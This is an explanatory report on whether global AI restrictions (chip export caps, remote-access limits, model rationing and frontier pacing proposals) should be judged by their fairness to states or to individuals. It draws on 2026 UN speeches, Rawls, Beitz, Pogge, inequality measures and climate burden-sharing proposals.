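# Nations or individuals: whom global AI restrictions must be fair to

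## AI restrictions and the people and states they affect

AI restrictions are rules that limit who may buy the specialised chips that AI runs on, who may use or train powerful AI models, or how fast companies may develop them. A few governments and companies write most of these rules, because a few countries hold most of the chips, money and engineers. But the rules also affect people and states far beyond those countries. For example, a ministry in Islamabad may be unable to buy the chips for a planned national data centre, and a clinic in Lagos may lose access to the American model it uses to read X-rays.

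Governments that restrict AI mostly cite security. They want to keep military rivals from catching up, keep dangerous tools away from criminals, or give safety research time to mature. Governments of countries that came late to AI often accept some of those reasons but still object that the rules are unfair to them. Judging that objection requires first deciding whom the rules must be fair to. Pakistan, for example, has a government with a development plan and more than 200 million people, many of them poor, and a restriction can affect the plan and the people differently. It could end the government's hopes of a domestic chip cluster without farmers noticing. It could also leave every ministry's plans intact but take a cheap medical tool away from people who have no other. Philosophers would call this a dispute about the unit of fairness, meaning the kind of thing (a state, a people or a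 person) whose treatment decides whether a rule is fair.

In this report, "compute" means the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. A "frontier model" is one of the most capable models at a given time.

### The restrictions in force or on the table

Export licences for chips are the most established kind of AI restriction. In October 2022 the United States began requiring a licence from its Commerce Department for sales of advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it extended the requirement to several dozen more countries. It has revised the controls repeatedly since then, including through a January 2025 plan to cap the number of chips most countries could buy and a further rule in November 2026. The seller normally applies for the licence and American officials decide, so the buyer's country is not a party to the proceeding.

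Limits on remote access to compute would close a gap in chip licensing. A company that cannot import chips can rent time on them over the internet in someone else's data centre, and export law written for shipped goods does not suit such rentals well. The Remote Access Security Act, which the US House of Representatives passed in January 2026, is meant to bring these rentals under export control.

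Under the third kind of restriction, governments or companies ration access to the models themselves. In June 2026 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in France and discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models. *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026) compares that discussion with a rival offer from China. As the summit closed, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, announced that Beijing was speeding up work on a global AI cooperation organisation and invited every country to join. China was also offering cheap or free models. A country that the United States does not trust may therefore still get access to AI, though it might get a weaker model and come to depend on China instead. For fairness, it matters that a "trusted partner" rule would sort people by the standing of their governments, so a nurse in an untrusted country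 would lose access for reasons that have nothing to do with her.

Pacing is the newest and least settled kind of AI restriction. It means slowing the development of frontier models so that safety work and oversight can keep up. The proposals of 2026 differ a good deal in what they would do and whom they would affect.

The first proposal to draw wide attention came from employees of the leading AI companies, who published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, pointed out that they were asking for preparation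 for later coordination, not for a slowdown now. The statement is not binding and sets no length for any pause.

In June, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for mandatory tests of advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He went further in a September essay, calling on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea but did not help fill in the details. Amodei supplied some of them in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation for the frontier companies, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days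 before a much stronger model may help build its successor.

US state lawmakers wanted something quicker than legislation, so they asked all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" at once, in a call published in September by the New York State Assembly (2026). The companies would negotiate the framework among themselves, and outsiders would be able to verify it. It would last until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability, which could take months or decades.

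The harm from an AI restriction depends heavily on how long it lasts. A farmer in Sindh who waits an extra 90 days for a better AI crop adviser loses its help for one season at most. If the wait is open-ended, she could go without it for many seasons, and nobody can predict how many.

None of these proposals is aimed at poor countries. OpenAI has argued that frontier safety rules should apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories that build the most capable systems, not to start-ups or small developers. Under such rules, a developer in Nairobi would have no new duties. But rules can also affect people they do not bind. If frontier development in California slows, everyone who would have used the resulting models gets them later.

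Whether pacing widens or narrows the gap between countries depends on its design. If the leading countries slow down while the rest carry on, those behind gain ground, but if the leaders also use chip licences to hold the others in place, the current ranking stays as it is. Several governments had the second design in mind when they spoke at the United Nations.

### What governments said at the UN in September 2026

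AI was a major topic at the UN General Assembly's annual meeting of leaders in New York. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) counted 128 mentions of AI in 194 national statements; four years earlier, five delegations had raised it. The Security Council also held its first meeting on the safety risks of frontier AI. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collected the positions of governments outside the West and China. Their speeches differ more than their shared vocabulary of divides and inclusion suggests in whether they focus on nations or individuals.

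India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, made the plainest claim on behalf of countries when he told the General Assembly that India believes in "the right of each nation" to shape its own AI ecosystem, with its own models and according to its own goals and priorities. In the same speech, he also appealed to the interests of individuals and of a group of states. webindia123's *EAM Jaishankar highlights AI role in human empowerment at UNGA* (2026) reports that he praised AI as a driver of "human empowerment", which is a benefit to individuals, and complained that "market denial" and non-market practices undermine the right of the Global South, the world's poorer countries as a group, to industrialise.

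South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a "Global AI Universal Basic Society", in which people would share in technological progress through AI-based healthcare, social security, labour, housing and culture. A Global AI Hub would ensure that "no country or individual" misses out on AI's fundamental benefits. This wording covers both countries and individuals, but it doesn't address the harder case, in which a policy includes every country and still leaves out most of the individuals in some of them. For example, a data centre in the capital does little for a village without electricity. Lee had made a similar proposal at the G7 in June, when he urged that all countries share in the benefits of AI, according to *President proposes sharing of AI with world, has chat with Trump* (2026), a report on South Korea's official website. The plan also serves a national interest. Choi Ki-chang's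 Korean-language report on Lee's UN speech, *李대통령, UN총회서 '건설적 기여국 연대' 제안* (2026), describes his ambition to make South Korea the global hub.

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, takes calls to slow AI down seriously, but he worries about who does the slowing. He told the Security Council that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), he argued that if a few set the pace while restrictions hold others back, existing divides grow and a safety agenda can become a strategy of exclusion. Because everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, the decisions "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals". This premise concerns all human beings, but Dar asked for open UN forums with universal participation, and the participants in UN forums are chiefly states. His argument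 therefore also has to assume that governments adequately represent the people who bear the risk.

Nigeria rejected the risk-first framing. Vice President Kashim Shettima, delivering President Bola Tinubu's statement, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." "Our" could mean the Nigerian state, the Nigerian people as a community, or 200-odd million individual Nigerians. Shettima went on to list uses of AI, including healthcare, education and agriculture. These fit the last reading best, but a government with industrial ambitions would list the same uses.

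Barbados made a different demand, which concerned procedure. Prime Minister Mia Mottley said that AI will affect every state and so "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Her demand would stand even if the existing rules happened to serve Barbadians well. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports that the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, made a related point in the Security Council. She said that developing countries should not simply receive norms they had little part in making, or be "mere users" of other people's technology. According to IANS's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026), Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Haji Hasan, asked for developing countries to be "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets".

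Argentina is the exception. President Javier Milei objected that government control of AI gives some people the power to limit what everyone else can create. His complaint is about unfairness to individual inventors, and the government responsible may well be their own. Objecting on behalf of individuals therefore does not have to mean objecting on behalf of the poor.

These speeches are good evidence of what governments want but rather poor evidence of what their citizens want or need, which limits what they show about fairness. Speakers at the UN are there to represent states. A landless labourer in Bihar does not speak there, and an Indian frontier model may or may not be among the labourer's priorities. The governments with the most power over AI also do not agree that the UN is the place to settle the matter. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council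 that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### States, peoples and nations; harms and wrongs

Diplomats use "state", "nation" and "country" almost interchangeably. The arguments about fairness need finer distinctions.

A *state* is a government with its legal institutions and territory. States hold seats at the UN, sign treaties and apply for exemptions. A *people*, as the American philosopher John Rawls used the word, is a society with its own political institutions and common life. He regarded a people as a moral actor that can keep or break its word and take offence at disrespect. A *nation* is a community united by shared identity and culture, with or without its own state. The Kurds are a nation spread over several states, and Nigeria is one state with several large communities that many would call nations. Jaishankar's "each nation" almost certainly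 means each state. Taken literally, it would give the Kurds a right to their own AI models, which no delegation was proposing.

To *harm* someone is to make them worse off, while to *wrong* someone is to violate a claim they hold, whether or not they end up worse off. The party who holds the claim is the *claimant*.

Being harmed and being wronged often go together, as when a thief takes a wallet, but either can happen without the other. Suppose exporting countries bar a small island state from buying advanced chips that it never had the money or electricity to use. The ban leaves the island no worse off, but its government might still say it was wronged because nobody consulted it, or because the exporters treated it as a suspect without grounds. Now suppose every country, including the island, negotiates a pacing agreement on equal terms, and the agreement delays a tool that would have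 benefited the islanders. The delay leaves them worse off, but it is much less clear that anyone has wronged them. Mottley's demand for a say is a demand not to be wronged. Shettima's list of hospitals and farms is mostly about harm, or at least about benefits that Nigerians would miss.

### Four questions inside "the unit of fairness"

People who disagree about whether to judge restrictions by their fairness to states or to individuals are often answering different questions. They tend to confuse four of them.

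1. Whose well-being counts in the end? Perhaps only the lives of individual people have value in themselves, or perhaps the flourishing of a political community matters over and above what it does for its members.
2. Who holds the claim? Here the issue is who the claimant is when a restriction is unfair, and so who has grounds to complain and to whom others owe an apology or a change of rule.
3. What is measured? An assessor might look at national income, the number of chips in a country, the consumption of the poorest households or the deaths of small children.
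4. Who speaks, and who is paid? Somebody must argue the case in the negotiation, and somebody must receive any compensation.

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Suppose the leading AI powers agree on a long pause and set up a fund for countries that lose by it, and a health economist in Abuja advises on how Nigeria's share should work. She thinks that only individuals count in the end, and that "Nigeria" has no well-being beyond that of Nigerians. She thinks the claimants are the patients who would have been diagnosed earlier if the pause had not delayed a better diagnostic model, and she wants to measure the loss in deaths and untreated illness. Yet she wants the fund to pay the Nigerian state, and Nigeria's delegation to argue for the money, because nobody can identify the particular patients who would have gained, the health ministry runs many of the clinics,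 and the agreement is between states.

She can consistently answer "individuals" to the first question and "states" to the last because her reason for the last answer is practical. A colleague at the foreign ministry might recommend the same payment for a different reason, arguing that Nigeria, as a self-governing community, has its own claim to build a modern economy and that the exporters owe it compensation for obstructing that.

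The difference between them matters if, for example, the ministry spends the money on a prestige data centre that serves the army and two banks. The economist then has a reason to bypass the state with the next payment, sending it through a vaccine programme or as cash to people's phones. The colleague has much less reason to do so, believing that the creditor has received what it was owed and that how Nigeria spends its own money is mainly for Nigerians to settle through their own politics.

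The Permanent Mission of India to the UN has said that if countries can bring compute, data, skills and safety "to each of our countries", they can close the AI divide "so that no one is left behind". The first phrase names states as the recipients, and the second names people as the ones who ultimately matter, which is the economist's position. The two phrases can be consistent because they answer different questions. The statement leaves out the assumption that what reaches a country also reaches everyone in it. Whether it does is a factual question, and the answer varies from country to country.

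Three families of views in political philosophy differ on whom global AI restrictions must be fair to. Cosmopolitanism is the view that every person, wherever they live, is an equal and ultimate unit of moral concern. Statism is the view that the most demanding duties of distributive justice, the duties to share wealth and opportunity fairly, hold only among people who share a state. Nationalism here is the view that nations have claims to govern themselves and that people may favour their own nation within limits.

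Cosmopolitanism, nationalism and statism address different questions. Cosmopolitanism primarily answers the first question, while nationalism mainly answers the second, by adding nations to the list of claimants. Statism concerns how much people owe each other and across which borders. A statist can therefore agree with a cosmopolitan that only individuals ultimately matter, a position known as *normative individualism*, and still deny that Americans owe Nigerians an equal share of what AI produces.

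## How counting countries or people changes the verdict

Rawls (1999), in *The Law of Peoples*, used a hypothetical case to separate people who think global justice is about societies from people who think it is about individuals. He imagined two internally just societies. Both protect equal basic liberties and fair opportunities, and both allow inequality only where it benefits their own worst-off members. However, the worst-off people in one society are poorer than those in the other. A global transfer could help the poorer group and leave both societies internally just. Rawls asked whether justice favours the transfer.

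To put invented figures on Rawls's example, suppose the worst-off people in a country called Arden live on $20,000 a year and the worst-off in Belmont live on $12,000. A transfer from Arden to Belmont would change these incomes to $19,500 and $13,000. Rawls was indifferent between the two distributions because he thought the aim was for every society to have just and stable institutions, and both countries have those with or without the transfer. A cosmopolitan would favour the transfer because it makes the poorest people better off.

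Rawls was indifferent only where both societies already have just institutions. He thought better-placed peoples must help societies whose circumstances prevent them from building such institutions, and some of the countries that came late to AI would probably qualify for that help. He also wanted fair terms of cooperation between peoples. But suppose a pacing agreement, negotiated on fair terms, lowers the income of Belmont's worst-off from $12,000 to $11,000 and leaves its courts, schools and elections working as before. On Rawls's view, Belmont has no complaint of justice about that result, though a cosmopolitan would say its poor may well have one.

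A real AI restriction affects nearly 200 states and 8 billion people, so judging it also requires a way to add up the effects.

### Three ways to measure world inequality

Economists who study world inequality have to choose what to count too. Milanovic (2024), in *The three eras of global inequality, 1820–2020*, distinguishes three measures that he first defined in 2005:

- Concept 1 compares the average incomes of countries and counts each country once, so Malta matters as much as India.
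- Concept 2 also compares average incomes but weights each country by its population. In effect, every person enters the calculation with their country's average income.
- Concept 3 compares individuals by their own incomes, wherever they live.

The choice between Concept 1 and Concept 2 matters most for very large and very small countries. China's growth since 1980 counts as a single data point under Concept 1, but as rising incomes for about a fifth of humanity under Concept 2. Slides from the World Inequality Lab (2025) show that ultra-small countries consistently have above-average incomes per head, so counting countries equally gives a lot of weight to a few rich people in very small countries.

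To find out how much inequality lies between countries and how much lies within them, Milanovic uses a measure called the mean log deviation. It is the average, over everyone in the world, of the logarithm of world mean income divided by the person's own income. It is zero if everyone has the same income, and it splits exactly into two parts:

L = Σ p_c ln(μ / μ_c) + Σ p_c L_c

Here p_c is country c's share of world population, μ_c is its mean income, μ is the world mean and L_c is the inequality inside the country. The first sum is the inequality that would remain if everyone had their country's average income (Concept 2), and the second is the inequality inside countries. The two sums add up to Concept 3.

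Inequality between countries fell from 81% of global inequality in 1988 to 55% in 2018, the latest year in Milanovic's data. Asian growth narrowed the gaps between countries, while inequality inside many large countries rose. The better-known Gini coefficient gives a between-country share of 78% for 2018, but 55% is the better estimate because the Gini can't be fully divided into inequality between countries and inequality within them. Its remainder combines inequality within countries with the overlap between their incomes, such as rich Indians who earn more than poor Americans.

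More recent estimates of household spending put the within-country share close to half. Brookings' *The present and future of global inequality* projects in its text that the share will pass half in the mid-2030s, but one of its chart headings indicates that it already has. The Global Development Institute in Manchester argues that the trends have flattened over the past decade. Total inequality between individuals remains very large. In 2025 the richest tenth of adults received 53% of world income and the poorest half 8%, according to the World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality*.

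For AI restrictions, this means national averages are a worse guide to individuals than they used to be. Differences in average income between countries accounted for about four fifths of world income inequality in 1988, but now account for only about half.

Most of Milanovic's figures adjust for the lower cost of food and rent in poor countries. With this adjustment, the median income in the rich countries of Europe, North America and Oceania is more than 8 times that in the poor "periphery", which excludes China. At market exchange rates, it is more than 22 times as high. A data centre in Lagos pays roughly the world price for chips, so the larger ratio is more relevant to access to compute.

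### Ten states, one restriction

The three ways of counting can give different verdicts on the same rule. Suppose an AI restriction affects ten poor states. It does not apply to nine of them, which have 10 million people each, and their national incomes rise by 10%, perhaps because investors move there. It applies to the tenth, which has 1 billion people, and that state's national income falls by 2%.

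The average change across the ten states is (9 × 10% − 2%) ÷ 10, or +8.8%. Weighted by population (in millions), it is (90 × 10% − 1,000 × 2%) ÷ 1,090, or about −1.0%.

Within the large state, the richest tenth holds half of the national income and sees its income fall by 10%. Everyone else shares the other half and sees their income rise by 6%. Half of −10% plus half of +6% gives the national figure of −2%, yet 900 million people are better off. Perhaps the rich own the conglomerates that had planned to build data centres, and farms and workshops get a steadier electricity supply because those data centres aren't built.

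If the gains in the small states reach everyone there, 990 million of the 1,090 million people gain, and the average of their individual percentage changes is +4.9%.

| Way of counting | Result | Verdict on the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Each state once | +8.8% | Good |
| States weighted by population | −1.0% | Bad |
| Each person's own gain or loss | 91% of people gain | Good for most people, and for most of the poor |

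Weighting states by population is the only method that leads to a verdict against the restriction here, although it looks like a sensible compromise because it gives a state of a billion people more weight than a state of 10 million. It assigns a loss of 2% to everyone in the large state, when each person there has either lost 10% or gained 6%.

None of the philosophical views amounts to choosing a row of the table. A diplomat who believes in the equality of states could point to the +8.8%, or to the nine governments out of ten that would vote for the rule. But a nationalist who thinks that each nation has its own claim to develop would not accept that gains elsewhere cancel the large state's complaint. A statist would mostly leave the split between the rich tenth and everyone else to the large state's own politics, and would ask whether outsiders had treated that state fairly. Rawls would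 ask whether the loss made it harder for the state to sustain just institutions.

Cosmopolitans would look at the 900 million people who gain, but they still have to decide how to compare those gains with the losses of the rich. Say the large state's average income is $2,000. Its richest tenth then have $10,000 each on average and lose $1,000 each. The others have about $1,100 each and gain about $67. For every person who loses $1,000, nine people together gain about $600. A cosmopolitan who only adds up dollars would see a loss for the country. One who thinks an extra dollar does at least 1.7 times as much good for the poorer group would see an improvement. That is a modest assumption, since the losers are nine times as rich as the gainers.

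The example also works in reverse. If the richest tenth gained 6% and everyone else lost 10%, the large state's income would still fall by 2%. Every figure based only on national averages would stay the same, even though 900 million poor people would be worse off.

### The same chip cap for India and Switzerland

The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 set limits country by country. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), eighteen close allies faced no restrictions on chip purchases, "countries of concern" faced tight ones, and most other countries fell in between. Ordinary buyers in each middle-tier country could together import up to about 50,000 advanced GPUs, the main kind of AI chip. A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double its country's cap.

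The regulation set the cap at 790 million units of processing performance, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* converts to roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. TrendForce, citing a Washington think tank, puts the equivalent at 49,901 Nvidia H100 chips. The cap was a total for 2025 to 2027, and officials would presumptively refuse licences above it, as ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes.

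India and Switzerland were both in the middle tier, with the same cap on chips. India has about 1,460 million people, so its cap came to about 34 chips per million. Switzerland, with about 9 million people, could have had about 5,600 per million, more than 160 times as many. Equalizing the caps per person would have meant lowering Switzerland's to about 300 chips or raising India's to about 8 million.

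Someone who counts states equally would see no unfairness between India and Switzerland, though both could object to the exemption for the 18 allies. Weighting states by population would make India's treatment look very unfair. Neither calculation shows how individuals were affected. Yemen, also in the middle tier, would have had more than 30 times India's allowance per person, but that would do little for a Yemeni family without reliable electricity.

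The cap's security purpose is also a reason not to scale it by population. The White House wanted to keep frontier training in the United States and its close allies and to stop adversaries from getting the chips. A cluster of 8 million chips would be just as dangerous in a country of 1.46 billion people as in a country of 9 million. An American official could therefore defend an equal cap without claiming that Indians matter less than the Swiss. But the official would still need to explain why a country with more people using its hospitals and schools shouldn't get more chips for them.

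India could have bought more than 34 chips per million people, because some purchases did not count towards the cap. Orders of up to about 1,700 GPUs were exempt, which would have covered most universities and hospitals. A company that met strict security standards could apply to become a "National Verified End User" and buy up to 320,000 GPUs over two years. Those purchases did not count towards the cap either, according to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a page from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. A single Indian conglomerate with that status could have bought more than six times the national cap. The cap would have most affected firms too big for the small-order exemption and too small to meet the security standards.

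The United States never enforced the rule. After protests from industry and American partners, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it, and it formally rescinded most of the rule on November 19, 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule that BIS issued that day also sorts buyers by country. For example, it added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because buyers there might divert them. Qualifying companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, so an Indonesian cloud company may need a licence when an American competitor in Jakarta does not.

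### What climate negotiators tried

The climate talks of the 2000s had the same trouble with national averages. India's government argued that the country should be free to keep growing on fossil fuels because the average Indian emitted less than 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, compared with 23 tonnes for the average American. Greenpeace India replied in *Hiding behind the poor* (Ananthapadmanabhan, Srinivas and Gopal, 2007) that this average protected rich Indians. Its survey of energy use and transport in 819 households found that people in the top income class, about 1% of the population, emitted 4.5 times as much as people in the poorest class. The 823 million Indians in the two poorest classes kept the national average down to 1.67 tonnes.

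Only 30 of the 819 households surveyed were in the top class, so the evidence is weakest for the group that matters most. The richest 1% also produced only about 3% of the emissions that the survey covered, which limits what the charge can prove, because India's average would have been low with or without them. Ananthapadmanabhan and colleagues accepted that India could demand to be treated differently from rich countries, and asked it to apply the same principle at home by expecting more of its own rich.

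National averages have since become less informative about emissions too. Chancel (2021) estimated that gaps within countries accounted for 63% of the inequality in individual emissions in 2019, up from about a third in 1990.

Chakravarty, Chikkatur and colleagues (2008), in *Climate Policy Based on Individual Emissions*, tried to set national targets without using national averages. They estimated how emissions were distributed among the people of each country, mostly from data on incomes, and combined the results into a single world distribution. Then they looked for a personal cap that would meet a global target if nobody exceeded it. Each country's target is the sum of what its people would emit under that cap:

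T_c = Σ min(e_i, cap)

where e_i is the projected emissions of person i in country c. To bring world emissions in 2030 down from a projected 43 billion tonnes to 30 billion, the cap had to be 10.8 tonnes per person. About 1.13 billion people would exceed it, including some 270 million Americans and 300 million Chinese. The United States would have to cut more than China because its high emitters were further above the cap. India had only about a million people above it in the estimates, so its target was essentially its projected emissions.

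Chakravarty and colleagues also calculated that guaranteeing everyone at least 1 tonne a year would raise the emissions of 2.7 billion people, but the personal cap would only have to fall from 10.8 to 9.6 tonnes to compensate. A limit strict enough to meet the target therefore need not hold back the poorest third of the world.

Under this method, a government could meet its target however it liked, for example by insulating flats or building railways, and would not have to ration individuals. On the four questions about the unit of fairness, Chakravarty and colleagues measured individuals but assigned the duties to states.

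When the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the work, Grubler and Pachauri (2009) objected that the burden would fall more on the middle class than on the rich. They also criticised the assumption that emissions rise with income in the same way in every country and at every stage of development. In the 2008 draft, several versions of that relationship had given broadly similar results, but this does not show that the same relationship holds everywhere. According to the draft itself, its data hid high emitters in countries such as India.

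Greenhouse Development Rights, a rival proposal, used an income threshold instead of an emissions cap. *The Greenhouse Development Rights Framework*, by Baer, Athanasiou and colleagues, sets the threshold at $7,500 per person per year after adjusting for local prices, about 25% above their estimate of a global poverty line. Income below the threshold does not count towards a country's capacity to pay, and emissions from consumption below it do not count towards the country's responsibility for climate change. Someone with $10,000 a year therefore adds $2,500 to their country's capacity, whichever country they live in. A country's share of the global bill is the average of its share of world capacity and its share of world responsibility since 1990.

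On these figures, the United States, with 4.5% of the world's people, owed 33.1% of the bill in 2010, while India, with 17.2%, owed 0.5%. India's share of the bill was projected to reach 2.3% by 2030 as more Indians crossed the threshold. Two of the proposal's creators worked at EcoEquity, whose response, *One billion high emitters* (2009), welcomed Chakravarty and colleagues' paper because both approaches would make the rich, or at least the "unpoor", pay.

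The two approaches separate rich from poor at very different incomes. The 10.8-tonne cap corresponds to an average income of about $39,000 in 2030, more than five times the $7,500 threshold. A shopkeeper in Delhi who earns $12,000 a year adds nothing to India's required cuts under the cap but adds to India's bill under the threshold. So even when individuals are counted, how much poor countries must do still depends on who is considered poor enough to be exempt.

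### Where carbon and AI differ

The Greenpeace argument applies fairly easily to AI. A government might ask for an exemption from chip limits on behalf of its poor, then give the chips to a bank and a defence contractor. Other governments would therefore have good reason to ask who will use the chips. The arithmetic of the climate proposals is much harder to apply to AI.

A regulator cannot work out a safe national limit on AI chips by adding up a fair allowance for each citizen, because chips are more dangerous when they are used together. A developer could use 100,000 chips in one data centre to train a powerful model, but the same chips scattered among ten thousand clinics would be far less useful for that. Carbon dioxide is different, because a tonne does the same damage whether one factory emits it or ten thousand cooking stoves do.

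Compute is also hard to assign to individuals or even to countries. Chakravarty and colleagues could estimate a household's emissions from its income, but a farmer in Bihar may use a model that runs in Singapore or Virginia, so India's 34 chips per million people does not measure how much AI Indians can use. The November 2026 US rule illustrates the problem, because it restricts chips for data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of compute to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries.

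Carbon budgets are nearly fixed, so whatever one person emits leaves less for others. A trained model is different because millions of people can use copies of it. Running the copies takes chips and electricity, which can be scarce, but a country with few chips may still get a lot of use from a small model that anyone can download. The Diffusion Rule did not restrict the publication of such models.

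A climate treaty can protect the poor by not charging them, but an agreement to slow frontier AI development cannot exempt a poor patient from the delay, because the diagnostic model she is waiting for has not been built yet. An income threshold could still be useful for deciding who pays into a compensation fund. If only income above $7,500 counted, India would owe a contribution for its software millionaires but not for its farm labourers.

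## The cosmopolitan case for judging by individuals

Counting people instead of countries can reverse the verdict on an AI restriction, but arithmetic can't show that people are the right thing to count. Cosmopolitans have an argument that they are. The German philosopher Thomas Pogge gave the usual definition of their view, and Steinhoff, in *Against Pogge's 'Cosmopolitanism'*, reports that nearly everyone who claims the label accepts it. The definition has three elements:

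- *Individualism*: the ultimate units of concern are human beings. Families, nations and states matter only indirectly, through their members.
- *Universality*: every living human being has this status equally, whatever their sex, race, class or religion.
- *Generality*: the status holds for everyone, so people must extend this concern to foreigners as well as compatriots.

Suppose an American licensing rule delays a new cancer-screening model by a year. Individualism means that a loss to Nigeria matters only if some Nigerians are worse off. Universality means that harm from the delay to a patient in Kano counts as much as the same harm to an equally ill patient in Boston. Generality means that the American official who drafts the rule must count the harm to the patient in Kano, even though that patient cannot vote in the United States.

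### Equal concern without a world state

A few thinkers since antiquity have used cosmopolitanism to mean a programme for world government, which Pogge, in *Cosmopolitanism*, calls *legal* cosmopolitanism. *Moral* cosmopolitanism is a standard for judging people's conduct and institutions, and it leaves open which institutions meet it. If a world state would probably end in despotism or civil war, as Rawls feared, moral cosmopolitans have a strong reason to oppose it, because people would suffer under it.

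In *Cosmopolitanism and sovereignty* (1992), Pogge preferred to spread government authority over several nested levels of territory. Other moral cosmopolitans could accept the present system of states. On AI, they might favour a global licensing agency, a treaty or nearly 200 national regulators, depending on which would serve people best.

### From country of birth to global rules

The case for judging global rules by what they do to individuals runs roughly as follows:

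1. Individual human beings are the ultimate units of moral concern.
2. A person's country of birth is morally arbitrary, because nobody chooses or deserves it.
3. Global rules have large effects on people's chances in life.
4. Therefore, whoever makes global rules must be able to justify them to each person they affect, starting with the worst off.

Country of birth greatly affects how a life goes. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites UNICEF figures showing that a child in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as a child in a high-income country. Rawls thought that race, sex and inherited wealth were morally arbitrary, and that a just society should limit their effect on its members' prospects. Tan (2001) argues in *Critical Notice*, a review of Rawls's *The Law of Peoples*, that nationality should be treated the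 same way.

Bad luck alone doesn't wrong anyone, though. Rawls said that the distribution of natural talents is neither just nor unjust, and that justice concerns what institutions do with it. The argument therefore needs the premise about global rules. Pogge's example is the trade rules that oblige countries to enforce drug patents. These rules suppress cheap generic copies, so some poor patients go without medicines that already exist. Nationality affects people even more directly under chip licensing, because officials look at the buyer's country before deciding whether to grant a license.

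The conclusion goes beyond the three premises by giving priority to the worst off, which requires a further argument. A utilitarian could accept all three premises and still choose whichever rule produces the most total well-being, even if the poorest lose.

### Beitz's global original position

Rawls made an argument of this kind for a single society. He imagined negotiators, one for each member, who must agree on the society's basic institutions. A "veil of ignorance" hides their clients' class, race, sex, talents and religion from them, so they can't tilt the rules in anyone's favour. Rawls called this set-up the *original position* and argued that the negotiators would choose equal liberties, fair opportunities and the *difference principle*, which permits economic inequality only where it benefits the worst off as much as possible.

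For international relations, Rawls repeated the thought experiment with a representative for each people instead of each person. The American political theorist Charles Beitz (1979) argued instead, in *Political Theory and International Relations*, that the veil of ignorance should hide citizenship too, and that every human being should have a representative in a single global session. He reasoned that if the difference principle is the right choice within a country, negotiators have no reason to choose differently for a larger group.

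Say the negotiators must pick one of two rules for AI chips, with these invented results:

| | Poorest tenth of humanity | Everyone else, on average | World average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | $800 a year | $14,000 a year | $12,680 a year |
| Rule B | $900 a year | $13,500 a year | $12,240 a year |

The difference principle favours Rule B. A negotiator willing to gamble might choose Rule A, because a client has a nine in ten chance of landing in the richer group. Rawls thought it would be reckless to gamble with a client's whole life when the client can't renegotiate afterwards. Philosophers still dispute whether that is enough to justify the difference principle. But both the gambler and the cautious negotiator consider what happens to individuals, regardless of which country the poorest tenth live in.

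Beitz also had to show that the world is enough like a single society for the experiment to apply. He began with natural resources, arguing that the citizens of a country with gold deposits did nothing to put the gold there, so they have no special claim to the wealth, even if their country never trades with anyone. This argument doesn't cover AI chips, which people design and manufacture.

Beitz's argument from trade applies better to chips. Countries trade, invest in each other and follow common rules on tariffs, currencies and property, which produces large benefits and burdens that wouldn't exist if each country were self-sufficient. He thought this raised the question of how to share them fairly, whether or not trade had made poor countries poorer. The chip industry is a clear case of such cooperation, since a typical AI chip is designed in California and made in Taiwan on Dutch machines.

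A global difference principle would move money from rich countries to poor ones, but it would also require a government to reduce inequality at home if that helped the world's poorest. Beitz pointed out that the worst-off group in the world need not be the population of any one state. States could still carry out most of the policies, because they are often better placed than individuals to do so. Like the health economist in Abuja, Beitz could support sending the payment to a government and still regard individuals as the claimants.

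No world government exists to enforce cosmopolitan principles. Beitz replied that an ideal fails only if people can never reach it, and that institutions and loyalties can change. This is a fair defence of the ideal, but it gives little guidance to an official writing a chip rule this year.

### A claim to benefit from AI

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, two Google DeepMind researchers writing in their own names, apply cosmopolitan arguments to technology. Their central argument is that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from the invention and use of advanced technologies. By "advanced" they mean technologies that could transform many areas of life and create enormous value, as they expect AI to do. The claim is to actual benefit, not just the opportunity to benefit. A free diagnostic app does nothing to satisfy the claim of a woman in rural Chad who has no phone signal.

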